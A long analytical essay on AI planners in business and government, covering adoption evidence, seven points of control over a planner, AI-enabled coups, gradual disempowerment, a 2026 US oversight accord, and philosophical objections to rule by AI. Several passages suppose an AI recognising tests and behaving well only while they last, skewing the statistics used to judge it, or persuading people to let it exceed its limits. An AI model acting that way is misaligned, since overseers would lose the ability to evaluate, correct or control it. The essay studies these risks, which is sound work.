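The most direct evidence that AI can spread know-how from the centre to local businesses comes from a large Chinese e-commerce platform. In 2024 the platform added generative AI, which draws on centrally built models and platform-wide data, to the software its sellers use to run their businesses. In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared adopters with similar non-adopters among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, and the smallest firms gained most in proportion to their size. Much of this growth was new business rather than sales taken from other sellers.

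This supports Goldfarb's point that central knowledge can make small firms more productive. It is less clear that such knowledge makes them more independent, because the platform controls the models and data their growth now depends on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *α* measures what a manager can do alone, which may not have increased much for a seller who would lose the tools by leaving the platform.

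Young companies built around AI don't fit the prediction of larger firms. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared them with other US start-ups of the same age and industry. The AI firms had 25% fewer staff, about 15% smaller shares of managers and entry-level workers, and flatter hierarchies, but investors valued them about as highly. But a firm with few employees can still dominate its market, and a firm with few managers may have one founder who decides everything. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted a one-person, billion-dollar company. Goldfarb says this could be seen as extreme concentration or as proof that an individual can compete with a corporation.

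The evidence on who adopts AI is mixed, and it depends on the kind of AI:

- **Large US companies.** Among public firms, the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely than others to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, according to *How Organizations Use AI* (2026). But the larger adopters used it less per employee.
- **The S&P 500.** Only 11% of these large US firms had built AI deeply into their business processes by 2025, and adoption rose with the number of employees only among technology firms, as *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports.
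- **Turkish firms.** Bilgin and Ottaviano (2026) found that larger firms were not more likely to adopt generative AI between 2021 and 2024. What mattered was how skilled their workers were. Older kinds of AI depended on both size and skills.
- **Small US businesses.** In February 2025, 11% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 7% of those with one to four, according to ITIF's *AI Can Improve US Small Business Productivity* (2025). Small firms have since narrowed the gap with large ones, the SBA Office of Advocacy's *AI in Business* reports.

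Generative AI therefore seems less tied to firm size than earlier AI was, which somewhat supports Goldfarb's expectation that it will spread widely. It can also enter a firm without an order from management. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that workers sometimes used AI in firms that had not officially adopted it.

The effect on competition is also mixed. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds that firms using non-generative AI did not gain significantly more market power. But sales were more concentrated where AI innovation was, and large incumbents often bought AI start-ups, so developing AI may concentrate an industry more than using it does. Babina warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (2026) that different measures of AI can lead to different conclusions, and these studies measure quite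 different things.

There is less evidence on the third prediction, that local managers will lose autonomy. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, Yildirim and co-authors conclude that firms that put more resources into automation tend to centralise decisions over time. Automation makes operations more predictable, so lower-level managers have fewer decisions to make. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces productivity gains from AI to lasting knowledge specific to each firm. This is consistent with AI turning know-how into a company asset, but it doesn't show whether headquarters then makes the decisions. A better test would follow a chain before and after it adopts AI and record who sets prices, orders stock and hires staff.

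### From a café chain to a country

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present their model as a reason to reconsider Hayek's case against central planning. In a footnote, Goldfarb objects to drawing "sweeping conclusions about Hayek, command economies, and socialism" from a model of firms. He writes that, by the same logic, the possibility of decentralisation would mean that AI might bring a new era of "entrepreneurial democratic capitalism". He leaves others to judge whether the link is credible.

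There are good reasons to share his doubt. The café managers agree to the ownership arrangement, and headquarters could pay them to give up their cafés, but a government can take decisions away from people without their consent. A chain that centralises too much loses customers to its rivals, while a country has only one national government. Calculating a *λ* for public policy would also require choosing an objective first.

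The model supports joint ownership where units gain a lot from joint direction and can do little alone, but not a single owner for the whole economy. Suppose ten city districts each set their own road charge. A high charge in one district sends cars into the next, so a city-wide planner could probably do better than ten separate ones. But a district library's opening hours hardly affect the neighbouring districts, and the district can run the library well by itself. An AI system could improve those hours by advising the librarian, without the decision moving to city hall.

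## Who would hold power if policy came from AI planners?

A city that used an AI planner to set its citywide road charge would officially be in charge of the planner, but would probably rent it from an AI company. That company might run the planner on another firm's computers, using traffic data from a third firm. Any of these parties, including the city, could change what drivers pay.

### Seven points of control

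Control over a planner has at least seven parts, and different people can hold them:

| Point of control | What its holder could do to the road charge | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Decide how much a poor driver's pound counts against an hour saved | Council or head of government |
| Training | Make the planner lean towards certain plans, whatever objective it receives | Developer |
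| Data | Choose which streets and which people the planner can see | Officials, or firms with sensors |
| Computing power | Decide how many plans the system can search, and for whom | Owners of chips and data centres |
| Access | Decide who may question the planner or test a rival plan on it | Developer |
| Enforcement | Collect the fines, or quietly let them lapse | Officials, police and courts |
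| Off switch | Stop the planner, or threaten to | Council, developer or data-centre owner |

Holding one of these often helps someone get the others. A developer already controls the planner's training, which affects how it interprets any objective the council writes down. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, points out in Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson* that outsiders cannot tell whether AI companies have biased their systems in their own favour. The developer also controls access to the planner, so once the council has let its traffic staff go, the developer may be able to change the objective too by threatening to end the contract.

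A head of government starts with command of the police, so she can order a developer to hand over a system, or seize the data centre if it is in her country. Officials have a weaker position. They can slow down a plan they object to because they collect the data and apply the rules, but they lose this power if cameras and software collect the data and issue the fines instead.

The planner itself could end up with power even without seeking it. If nobody on the council can follow its plans or run the traffic without it, the council can still switch it off, but not without serious disruption. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) already treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. It notes that these systems screen job applicants, decide on loans and make trades with little human involvement, but it doesn't claim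 that they are persons. A bank, however, chooses what its loan system optimises and can replace it, so for now the power over borrowers still belongs mostly to the bank.

Some points of control lie outside the United States. Davidson says that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly half of the world's advanced AI computing capacity, and that no other company's chip-making machines come close to those of ASML in the Netherlands. Both governments could demand access to the best AI systems in return for these supplies, though the Dutch have so far made little use of their position. Davidson also suggests that America's allies could ask for a kill switch on its AI data centres, so that the United States would never risk cutting off their access. Their threat to use it would be believable because allies who had already lost access would have little more to lose, but it is harder to see why the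 United States would agree to the switch.

### A capable planner with a cruel objective

A planner that pursues its objective more effectively helps only if the objective is good. Acemoglu makes this point in his essay for Project Syndicate, using the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible from the region, for political reasons and possibly because he wanted to devastate Ukraine, so the famine did not result from a failure to compute the right allocations. On this account, a superhuman planner working for Stalin would have found more of the grain that people had hidden.

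Historians still disagree about how much of the Soviet famine of 1932–33 Stalin intended. Bad planning contributed to it, since collectivisation had disrupted farming and officials had expected larger harvests. But the state kept collecting grain after reports of starvation reached Moscow, so better forecasts alone would not have saved the victims. The famine is good evidence that central planning failed for reasons beyond a lack of computers, but it is less informative about a planner that works for a government voters can remove.

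The famine also shows that people often carry out terrible orders. The Soviet state found the many thousands of people it needed to search farms and take away the grain.

### When orders no longer need people

Rulers have never been able to count on everyone to obey. Davidson gives the example of a president who orders mass surveillance of doubtful legality. Officials would probably question and delay the order, and soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal commands. Leaders depend on hundreds or thousands of such people. An AI system could replace these people, and its developer could train it to obey every instruction.

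Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 20 officials, any of whom can block it, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the order gets through with a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%. If obedient AI systems take over 15 of the 20 jobs, the probability rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%. Real officials don't decide independently, because one refusal can encourage others and one dismissal can frighten them all. A ruler can also find five loyal people more easily than twenty, which would raise the probability further.

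Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe three ways in which states depend on their citizens:

- **Taxes.** Most governments live on what their people earn, so they gain from an educated and productive population. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, because even their autocratic governments had to invest in schools and the rule of law.
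- **Security.** Police and soldiers come from the population. A government that harms their families too badly risks a coup, or an army that stands aside during an uprising.
- **Law.** People write, interpret and apply the rules, and they use discretion when a rule does not fit the case.

AI could weaken all three. Companies that run on AI would pay more of the taxes, while automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the need for soldiers and could stop protests before they grew. Rulers would have reasons to want this. Kulveit and colleagues note that if someone successfully controls AI systems, those systems don't take bribes, build their own following or object for reasons of conscience.

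The mechanism works only if the AI systems are capable and reliably obedient. A developer could instead train them to refuse illegal orders, which Davidson thinks is critical for any system that replaces officials. Whoever decides which orders the system treats as illegal would then gain some of the power that thousands of officials and soldiers used to share.

### Coup, neglect or drift

Writers who accept this mechanism disagree about what follows from it. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about deliberate seizures of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they argue that a small group, perhaps from a government or an AI company, could take over a country by using AI systems in place of the many people a coup has usually needed.

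Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, are more worried about neglect. They argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in charge by voting or revolting. If AI does the work more cheaply, people no longer bring in money, so nobody powerful gains by paying for their schools, roads or wages. Even if parents still wanted human teachers, a government would have no financial reason to fund the classrooms.

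Drago and Laine's model is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its people. Many such states serve their citizens badly, but not all do. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

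Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power, so how much they spend on the public depends on the threats they see. This suggests the curse is avoidable as long as people can still threaten their rulers. But AI could also remove that reason for generosity by protecting rulers from revolt. The intelligence curse is therefore much more dangerous in a country that also automates its police and army.

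Norway is a more hopeful case. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia, and its citizens live very well. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive this kind of income. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what happens when most people earn almost nothing.

Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of revenue that comes from taxes on companies to tell whether the curse has begun. In the average OECD country, that share was 11.5% in 2022. If it rises towards the share that oil states get from oil, governments will depend less on their citizens' earnings. A rise would not by itself show that citizens had lost influence, because people without jobs can still vote for higher taxes on AI companies. Drago and Laine reply that people without money struggle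 to make demands, and that a country which taxed AI to pay everyone an income could fall behind its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower drift, requiring no plot, in which even the people at the top may lose control. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses to one that doesn't, and the winner then uses some of its profits to argue for looser rules, as the tobacco industry did for decades. States face the same pressure from rival states. Changes in the economy, culture and government then reinforce each other, so people can't easily use one of them to repair another.

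At the end of this process, politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean. A president might keep every formal power and be unable to use it for anything the systems had not suggested. The three accounts therefore differ about who would gain:

| | Does anyone plan it? | What do people lose first? | Who ends up with power? |
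|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | Yes, a small group | The ability to block the group by refusing | The group |
| Intelligence curse | No, but some actors profit | Their economic value to the powerful | States and companies that control AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Influence over the economy, culture and state | Possibly no human at all |

These differences affect what worried citizens should watch for. An intelligence service might uncover a planned coup, but it would find no conspirators behind a fall in the share of income going to wages, or behind a parliament whose members no longer read the bills they pass.

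*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving while people lose influence. Building advanced AI takes chip factories, power grids and peaceful trade, which a society in serious trouble might not be able to maintain. This is a good objection to versions in which society collapses, but it matters less for the milder version Kulveit and colleagues also describe, in which the economy grows quickly and people live comfortably but have less and less say.

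### DOGE and the wish for obedient officials

The US government offers an early test of whether leaders want to use AI in this way. DOGE used AI to look for regulations to repeal and hoped to give it various other government tasks. Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell argue in "AI as Social Technology" that speculation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human mental work, helped inspire the project.

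In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell writes that people who expect AGI soon often picture a bureaucracy as a machine for carrying out the leader's programme. They see its main fault as lower levels not doing as they are told. On this view, AI looks like the solution because it could replace slow or hostile officials. Farrell adds that the same tools would help the Chinese Communist Party carry out its programme perfectly.

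Other explanations of DOGE give AI a smaller role. Its stated purpose was to cut waste. One of Farrell's readers traces it to the "unitary executive", a much older theory that the president should control the whole executive branch. Farrell and Shalizi themselves write that DOGE had many overlapping causes, and Farrell would be startled to learn that Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, had been reading online manifestos about technology. Davidson describes DOGE as a drive against inefficiency, but also sees in it an early version of the reasoning leaders would use to replace officials with systems that never resist.

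DOGE is weak evidence that AI can already remove the need for human cooperation. According to Farrell and Shalizi, its AI tools often did their work very badly, and a government can dismiss officials without any AI. DOGE is better evidence that some people near the top of a government would prefer obedient software to officials who argue.

Farrell contrasts DOGE with reformers who also want a more effective government but would give officials more freedom, so that they can respond faster to the public and help revise goals that turn out to be wrong. The same software could support either approach. A city could use AI to pass on what its traffic warden knows about the baker's van so that the mayor's office can overrule him, or it could authorize the warden to cancel the baker's fine on the spot.

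### Who controls the leading systems in late 2026?

Whoever controls the best AI systems now would have a head start if a government handed its policy to an AI planner. When Davidson gave his interview in 2026, all the leading AI companies were American, and so were most of the data centres for advanced AI. Anthropic and the US government decided who got access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from wide release because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic shared the model mainly with US companies and, as far as Davidson knew, with no government except the US government.

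On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whom Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists by name. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor a model during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats.
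2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. It sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

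Outside auditors could make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous model. But the companies keep control of training, access and the off switch, and Congress, the courts and the public have no role. The accord is also mainly about whether a model works as intended, so a system that faithfully helped its owner take power might pass all four layers.

On 4 October, US President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which is to consult groups including AI companies, consumers and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities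 of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm contrasts this light approach with a June order that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before their release.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It organises the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI, and has asked prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges or settle. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the effects are not yet known. Such notice can keep two offices from working on the same case, but it also gives a few senior officials an early chance to stop a case against a company the White House favours or speed up one against a company it dislikes.

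By early December, the companies had met government representatives to discuss the next steps. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to have the internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, and that they want the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. So nobody knows yet whether the auditors will be able to make a company change anything.

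Some older checks on a president still work, including elections, rulemaking procedures and courts. American voters made clear in the midterm elections that they view AI unfavourably, according to *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Trump is still trying to improve the technology's image by renaming it, and says the financial regulator will soon make "super intelligence" a mandatory term. To bind companies, the regulator would probably have to conduct a formal rulemaking and weigh the costs, and it could face a free speech lawsuit.

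The situation in late 2026 therefore fits none of the three accounts completely. A few companies hold most of the points of control over the leading systems. The White House needs their technology, and they need the government's police, prosecutors and power to write binding rules.

### The case for worrying less

A few people already hold a great deal of power. Acemoglu points out that Google and Microsoft were centralising information before anyone had built an AI planner, and the tobacco companies got their way for decades in a system that ran entirely on human labour. A good planner might weaken some powerful groups. A council with its own forecasts, for example, would no longer have to trust a traffic study paid for by a property developer. These are fair reasons not to compare AI planners with an ideal democracy. But people can at least strike against their employers, vote governments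 out or refuse to serve them, and the worry is that these options would lose their force.

Rival planners might also check each other. If several companies offered planners, a government could change supplier, and each company would have a reason to expose flaws in the others' plans. But Davidson expects few rivals, perhaps one major project in China and a few in the United States, because the largest systems gain disproportionately from extra computing power. Rivalry can help protect people against a coup by a single ruler, but it is a weaker defence against gradual disempowerment because it encourages every competitor to hand more decisions to AI.

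AI could also strengthen citizens and legislatures. Davidson suggests it could tell people what their government is doing and whether this serves their interests, and tell policymakers what people want. AI systems could also explore thousands of possible agreements between two governments within a day and leave the final decision to politicians, so that democracies could keep up with fast-moving events. An opposition councillor could use her own planner to test the mayor's road charge and propose a cheaper one. All this depends on access to AI, and her planner would help her much less if the mayor had a far better one or could see her questions.

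*All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, says that many on the left in the 1960s hated computers because they were large machines that served the military. Hobbyists then helped to make them small and cheap enough for ordinary people. The post acknowledges that AI is moving in the opposite direction, towards larger systems in larger data centres, but argues that voters and institutions can still choose how to distribute the power. The history of computers shows that a technology can spread after a centralised start, although computers spread largely because their cost fell.

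Spreading AI widely has its own dangers. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, borrow the "narrow corridor" theory of Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, which holds that a society stays free only while the state and the people are both strong enough to check each other. A state that becomes too strong turns into a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls everyone, while one that becomes too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that can't enforce its laws or protect anyone.

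AGI could push a society out of the corridor on either side. Suppose every large delivery firm has an AI system that finds loopholes in the road charge and appeals every fine, while the city has only a few overworked clerks. The firms stop paying, while a plumber with one van still pays the full charge. A capable AI planner in city hall might then restore the balance, so opposing all state use of AI would not necessarily leave people freer.

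Because the most powerful AI systems could help attackers as well as citizens, some people conclude that the government or one careful laboratory should control them. *All Watched Over* accepts that these risks are real but warns that governments have often used real threats to take away people's freedom. There were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, but the measures against them did more harm than good.

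Better AI doesn't automatically make a state stronger, either. Bullock and colleagues describe a government that used an AI model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms the model identified did not exist, but the tax department acted on the findings slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so. A would-be despot would face similar delays as long as people still had to carry out the last steps.

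## Is government by AI planners rule by a wise elite?

Suppose the people who control an AI planner are honest, and the planner designs better policy than anyone else could. Some people would still object to living under it, because they don't think knowing best gives anyone the right to rule. Philosophers have argued about this for over two thousand years, but until recently they considered only human rulers.

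### The argument for rule by the wise

The case for epistocracy has three steps:

1. Some answers to political questions are better than others.
2. Some people find the better answers more reliably than the rest.
3. Those people should therefore rule.

Plato made the most famous case for rule by a wise elite in the *Republic*, in the fourth century BC. He compared a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation. They dismiss the one real navigator as a stargazer. Plato wanted philosophers to rule after decades of training. John Stuart Mill preferred a milder system, in which most people would vote but some would have more votes than others. In 1859 he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer and five or six for a lawyer or a doctor.

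The best-known defender today is Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University. He argues from the example of juries that it would be wrong to enforce a verdict if the jurors had slept through the evidence, or had convicted a man because they disliked his face. Elections also impose serious decisions on people who can't opt out, so Brennan thinks people have a right to a competent electorate. One of his proposals is an "epistocratic veto", under which a council of citizens who had passed a demanding exam could strike down laws but not make them. In another, everyone votes and takes a quiz on basic political facts. Statisticians then estimate how the same public, with the same mix of incomes, ages and races, would have voted if it had known all the answers.

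Full AI rule goes further than the quiz scheme, in which a calculation already determines the final decision. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI system that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to it. His argument depends partly on this definition, which assumes that the planner makes better decisions than everyone else. It is harder to say whether the objections would fail against a planner that someone might build.

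### Knowledge and virtue

The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by people with superior knowledge "guardianship". He thought guardians would have to know which goals are worth pursuing, want to pursue them even when tempted to do otherwise, and know which means would work. No group of people had ever shown that it had all three qualities. Dahl used nuclear strategy to show that technical expertise is not enough. Physicists and generals know how warheads work, but they can't work out from this how much danger a country should accept to defend an ally.

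An AI planner might escape part of this objection. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligent system might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human could have. It would also lack many human temptations, such as giving a contract to a cousin or moving a bus route to raise the value of one's own house.

But a planner without human temptations is not necessarily virtuous in Dahl's sense. If the mayor sets its objective, her virtue is what matters, and winning an election doesn't show that she is wise. "Rule by a wise elite" is the wrong description of this arrangement. Although the planner has the expertise, the elite are the people who instruct it, and they weren't chosen for their wisdom. It would be rule by the wise in Plato's sense only if the planner also chose the objective and chose it well.

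Good rulers are also hard to recognise. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) argues that epistocracy cannot be put into practice because there is no way to identify politically competent people. An exam can test what voters know, but not whether they will vote for moral reasons. AI systems are easier to test in one respect, because engineers can put the same system through thousands of invented situations, including ones in which it could profit its owner by cheating the public. But a capable system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Examining the system's internal processing could help, though Rost notes that current methods identify individual features of that processing and do not explain the system's decisions.

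### Hidden bias

David Estlund, the philosopher who coined the word "epistocracy", takes seriously the argument that those who know better should rule, but doesn't think it defeats democracy. One of his replies is that any test of competence will favour some kinds of people, who may share a bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good. Suppose half of a city's adults drive, but 80% of those who pass a test on transport economics are drivers. If only people who passed could vote on the road charge, they might undervalue buses without realising it. Nobody could be sure of correcting for such biases, because the worst may be ones that no one has noticed.

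Philosophers call this the demographic objection, and *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy* distinguishes two versions of it. The first is that it is unjust in itself for some groups to have more political power than others. The second is that the results could be bad, because groups that already have advantages might neglect the rest. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* replies that neither version works. It argues that the worry about results doesn't apply to some forms of epistocracy and rests on questionable empirical assumptions when applied to the others. Critics could question the assumption that people vote for their own group's interests, for example, since many seem to vote for what they think is good for the country.

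An AI planner belongs to no social group. If it made all the decisions, ordinary citizens would be equal in having no political power. This answers the complaint that some groups have more power than others, but few people would find it reassuring. Whoever built or instructed the planner would still have more power than everyone else.

The planner could still be biased, because people wrote the texts it learned from and chose how to train it. A council could look for such a bias by describing the same street to the planner a thousand times and changing only the residents' incomes, a test it could never run on a voter. But this finds only the biases that somebody thinks to test for, and Estlund was worried about the ones that nobody does.

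Simon Goldstein's *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem* raises an objection that does not depend on who the competent are. It asks how people would behave once Brennan's veto existed and everyone had adjusted to it. Epistocracy moves some authority away from the median voter, the one in the middle of the range of opinion. An AI planner with decision rights could do the same, so showing that it has no class interest would not answer the objection.

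### Many minds

The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy by the epistocrats' own standard, arguing that it is a better way to find good answers. People who think differently get stuck in different places, so a diverse group can solve problems that a group of experts who all think alike cannot.

A formula from the social scientist Scott Page shows how this works for predictions:

crowd's squared error = average squared error of its members − spread of their guesses

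The crowd's guess is the average of its members' guesses, and the spread is the average squared distance of those guesses from the crowd's guess. Suppose a road charge would make 30% of drivers switch to the bus. A plumber guesses 20% and a bus planner guesses 44%, so they are off by 10 and 14 points. Their squared errors are 100 and 196, which average 148. Their joint guess is 32%, and each of them is 12 points from it, so the spread is 144. Subtracting the spread from the average squared error gives the crowd's squared error of 4, which means its guess is two points off.

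The formula guarantees that a crowd does at least as well as its average member, but not that it beats its best one. A planner that guessed 31% would have a squared error of 1. So this argument fails against a sufficiently accurate planner when there is a correct answer to predict. It is less clear that existing systems are accurate enough, because a human crowd outperformed all three older models in Spiro's forecasting test. Running many copies of one system would help little because they would share most of their mistakes. Rost adds that nobody has worked out whether Landemore's argument still holds when one of the minds is unlike any human mind.

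Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system might reduce or even eliminate the value of public participation for getting things right. To do so, it would have to collect by itself all the evidence that the public could have supplied, which would be difficult. People might stop being useful for predicting a policy's effects long before they stop being useful for reporting their own circumstances. A baker may have no idea how the charge will affect traffic, but she knows that her van has nowhere else to stop.

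### From expert to boss

Estlund accepts the first two steps of the argument for epistocracy but rejects the third, that knowing better entitles someone to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but this doesn't entitle her to lock his fridge. Greater intelligence doesn't turn expertise into authority, so the objection applies to an AI planner as much as to a human expert.

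Brennan reasonably replies that majorities aren't obviously entitled to be boss either. He claims only that nobody has a right to rule incompetently, not that competent people have a natural right to rule. If either a careless majority or a careful planner has to decide on the road charge for the whole city, neither can easily answer Estlund's question.

Defenders of democracy can answer that voters authorise their rulers on conditions and can withdraw that authority. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that a superintelligent ruler would make this authority unconditional, because nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgement. People might also stop believing that their claims count simply because they make them, which would damage their self-respect. But patients refuse surgery without being qualified to argue with the surgeon, and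 the law protects their right to do so. A society could keep a similar right to refuse a planner's advice. The worry about unconditional authority is more convincing as a prediction about habits, since people who always defer may forget that they have the right to refuse.

The same question arises for the people who train the planner. Steingrüber and Baum discuss letting experts decide which values an AI system should have. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider two reasons why this might be wrong even if the experts chose well: it might give some people illegitimate authority over others, or it might let them coerce others illegitimately. They find the charge of coercion more promising, but say that it succeeds only if four things are true:

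- Training an AI system a certain way can really coerce its users.
- That coercion would be illegitimate.
- A democratic choice of values would justify the coercion.
- The experts could not justify it in some other way.

It is debatable whether a chatbot coerces someone by refusing a request, but a planner that fines people clearly coerces them. The argument is therefore much stronger against AI government than against AI assistants. Whether a vote would justify the fines depends partly on what voters could know about the values they were choosing.

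### What a people might lose

Although Donahue thinks AI rule avoids the usual objections, he rejects it. In his Collective Moral Achievement Objection, he argues that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to individuals, enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. A people that did the right thing only because a wise ruler ordered it could take little credit. The objection does not depend on the planner making mistakes, so improving the AI would not resolve it.

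Under government by AI planners, people might no longer be able to see reforms as their own achievements. In 1792, for example, the British Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade, with around 390,000 signatures, and it banned the trade in 1807. Many British people think of the ban as something their country achieved, and they could not think so if an AI planner had imposed it.

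But the example also shows that the objection is weak where a bad decision would do grave harm to others, which is also where defenders of AI rule think their case is strongest. If a planner had imposed the ban in 1792, British ships would have carried several hundred thousand fewer people into slavery. Those people had far more at stake than the British had in their moral record. A nation's chance to improve itself could hardly justify such a delay, and the delay would itself count against that record.

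People under AI rule could still achieve some things together, such as taking in refugees, overcoming their prejudices or looking after the old without a law requiring it. Choosing to hand over power might itself be an achievement, much as a drinker does well to give his car keys to a friend. But only one generation could make that choice, and later generations would live with the result.

The objection is more useful as a guide to which decisions people should keep. Deciding how to weigh a pound charged to a poor driver against an hour saved is a moral choice that a city could later be proud or ashamed of, so people should make it. A machine can calculate the charge for each quarter of an hour, since that involves no such choice.

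### The right to rule

Even a government that leaves its people plenty to achieve needs legitimacy. Philosophers have proposed several tests for it, and an AI planner does better on some than on others.

John Rawls thought that political power is legitimate only if rulers can justify it by public reason, meaning reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. A city could meet this standard by saying that the charge saves 10,000 hours a day and that the revenue pays for buses, but not by saying that the planner's calculations favour the charge for reasons nobody can follow. Jürgen Habermas also wanted laws to grow out of discussion among free and equal citizens, so even a perfectly clear explanation from a planner would not be enough if the citizens took no part.

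Joseph Raz's view is more favorable to AI. He argued that an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by deciding for themselves. Suppose a plumber who wants to reach her jobs on time succeeds 70% of the time when she picks her own route and 90% when she follows the planner's instructions. She then has good reason to obey the planner on routes, even if she doesn't understand how it works. A bus driver who is on time 95% of the time on his own doesn't have that reason. For Raz, authority can vary from person to person and from subject to subject, and it does not extend to matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, so a planner might have authority over traffic lights but not over which religion to follow.

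The plumber knows the planner is better because she remembers her own record. Rost thinks this check would fail with a far more capable planner. Once it had changed the whole city, nobody would know how things would have gone without it, and it might be able to influence the statistics people use to judge it. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those statistics measure what people care about. Keeping some districts unplanned for comparison would help people judge traffic policy, but not a tax or foreign policy that covers a whole country.

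Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power, even power used kindly. A slave whose master is always kind is still unfree, because the master could change his mind and the slave could do nothing about it. A state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control over it equally. On this view, a benevolent planner still makes people unfree unless they can effectively challenge what it does.

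Rost argues that a superintelligent planner's capability alone would give it unchecked power, so no reform of the institution could remove that power. This conflates intelligence with power. Chess programs play far better than any human but dominate nobody, because they control nothing outside the game. An army could overpower the parliament it obeys, yet many countries have kept their armies under civilian control for centuries by dividing commands and controlling military funding. Whether a planner dominates people depends on the decision rights it holds and how badly they would manage without it. But the comparison with armies is only partly reassuring, because soldiers are citizens who can refuse an order, and a planner might be clever enough to persuade people to let it exceed its limits.

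### Rost's six tests

Tony Rost's preprint brings these theories together. He imagines a single superintelligent system with a limited job, such as monitoring a treaty, while human governments keep everything else and can suspend or dissolve it. He assumes that the system sincerely tries to do this job. He then applies six tests, each of which he first tries out on an existing institution:

| Test | Existing institution | Rost's finding for a superintelligent authority |
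|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can citizens judge its reasons? | Algorithm used in criminal sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Non-domination: can people challenge it? | European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it stay within the job that lower levels can't do? | National parliaments' power to object to EU laws | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |
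| Resilience: does government survive if it breaks? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |
| Accountability: must it explain itself and face sanctions? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |

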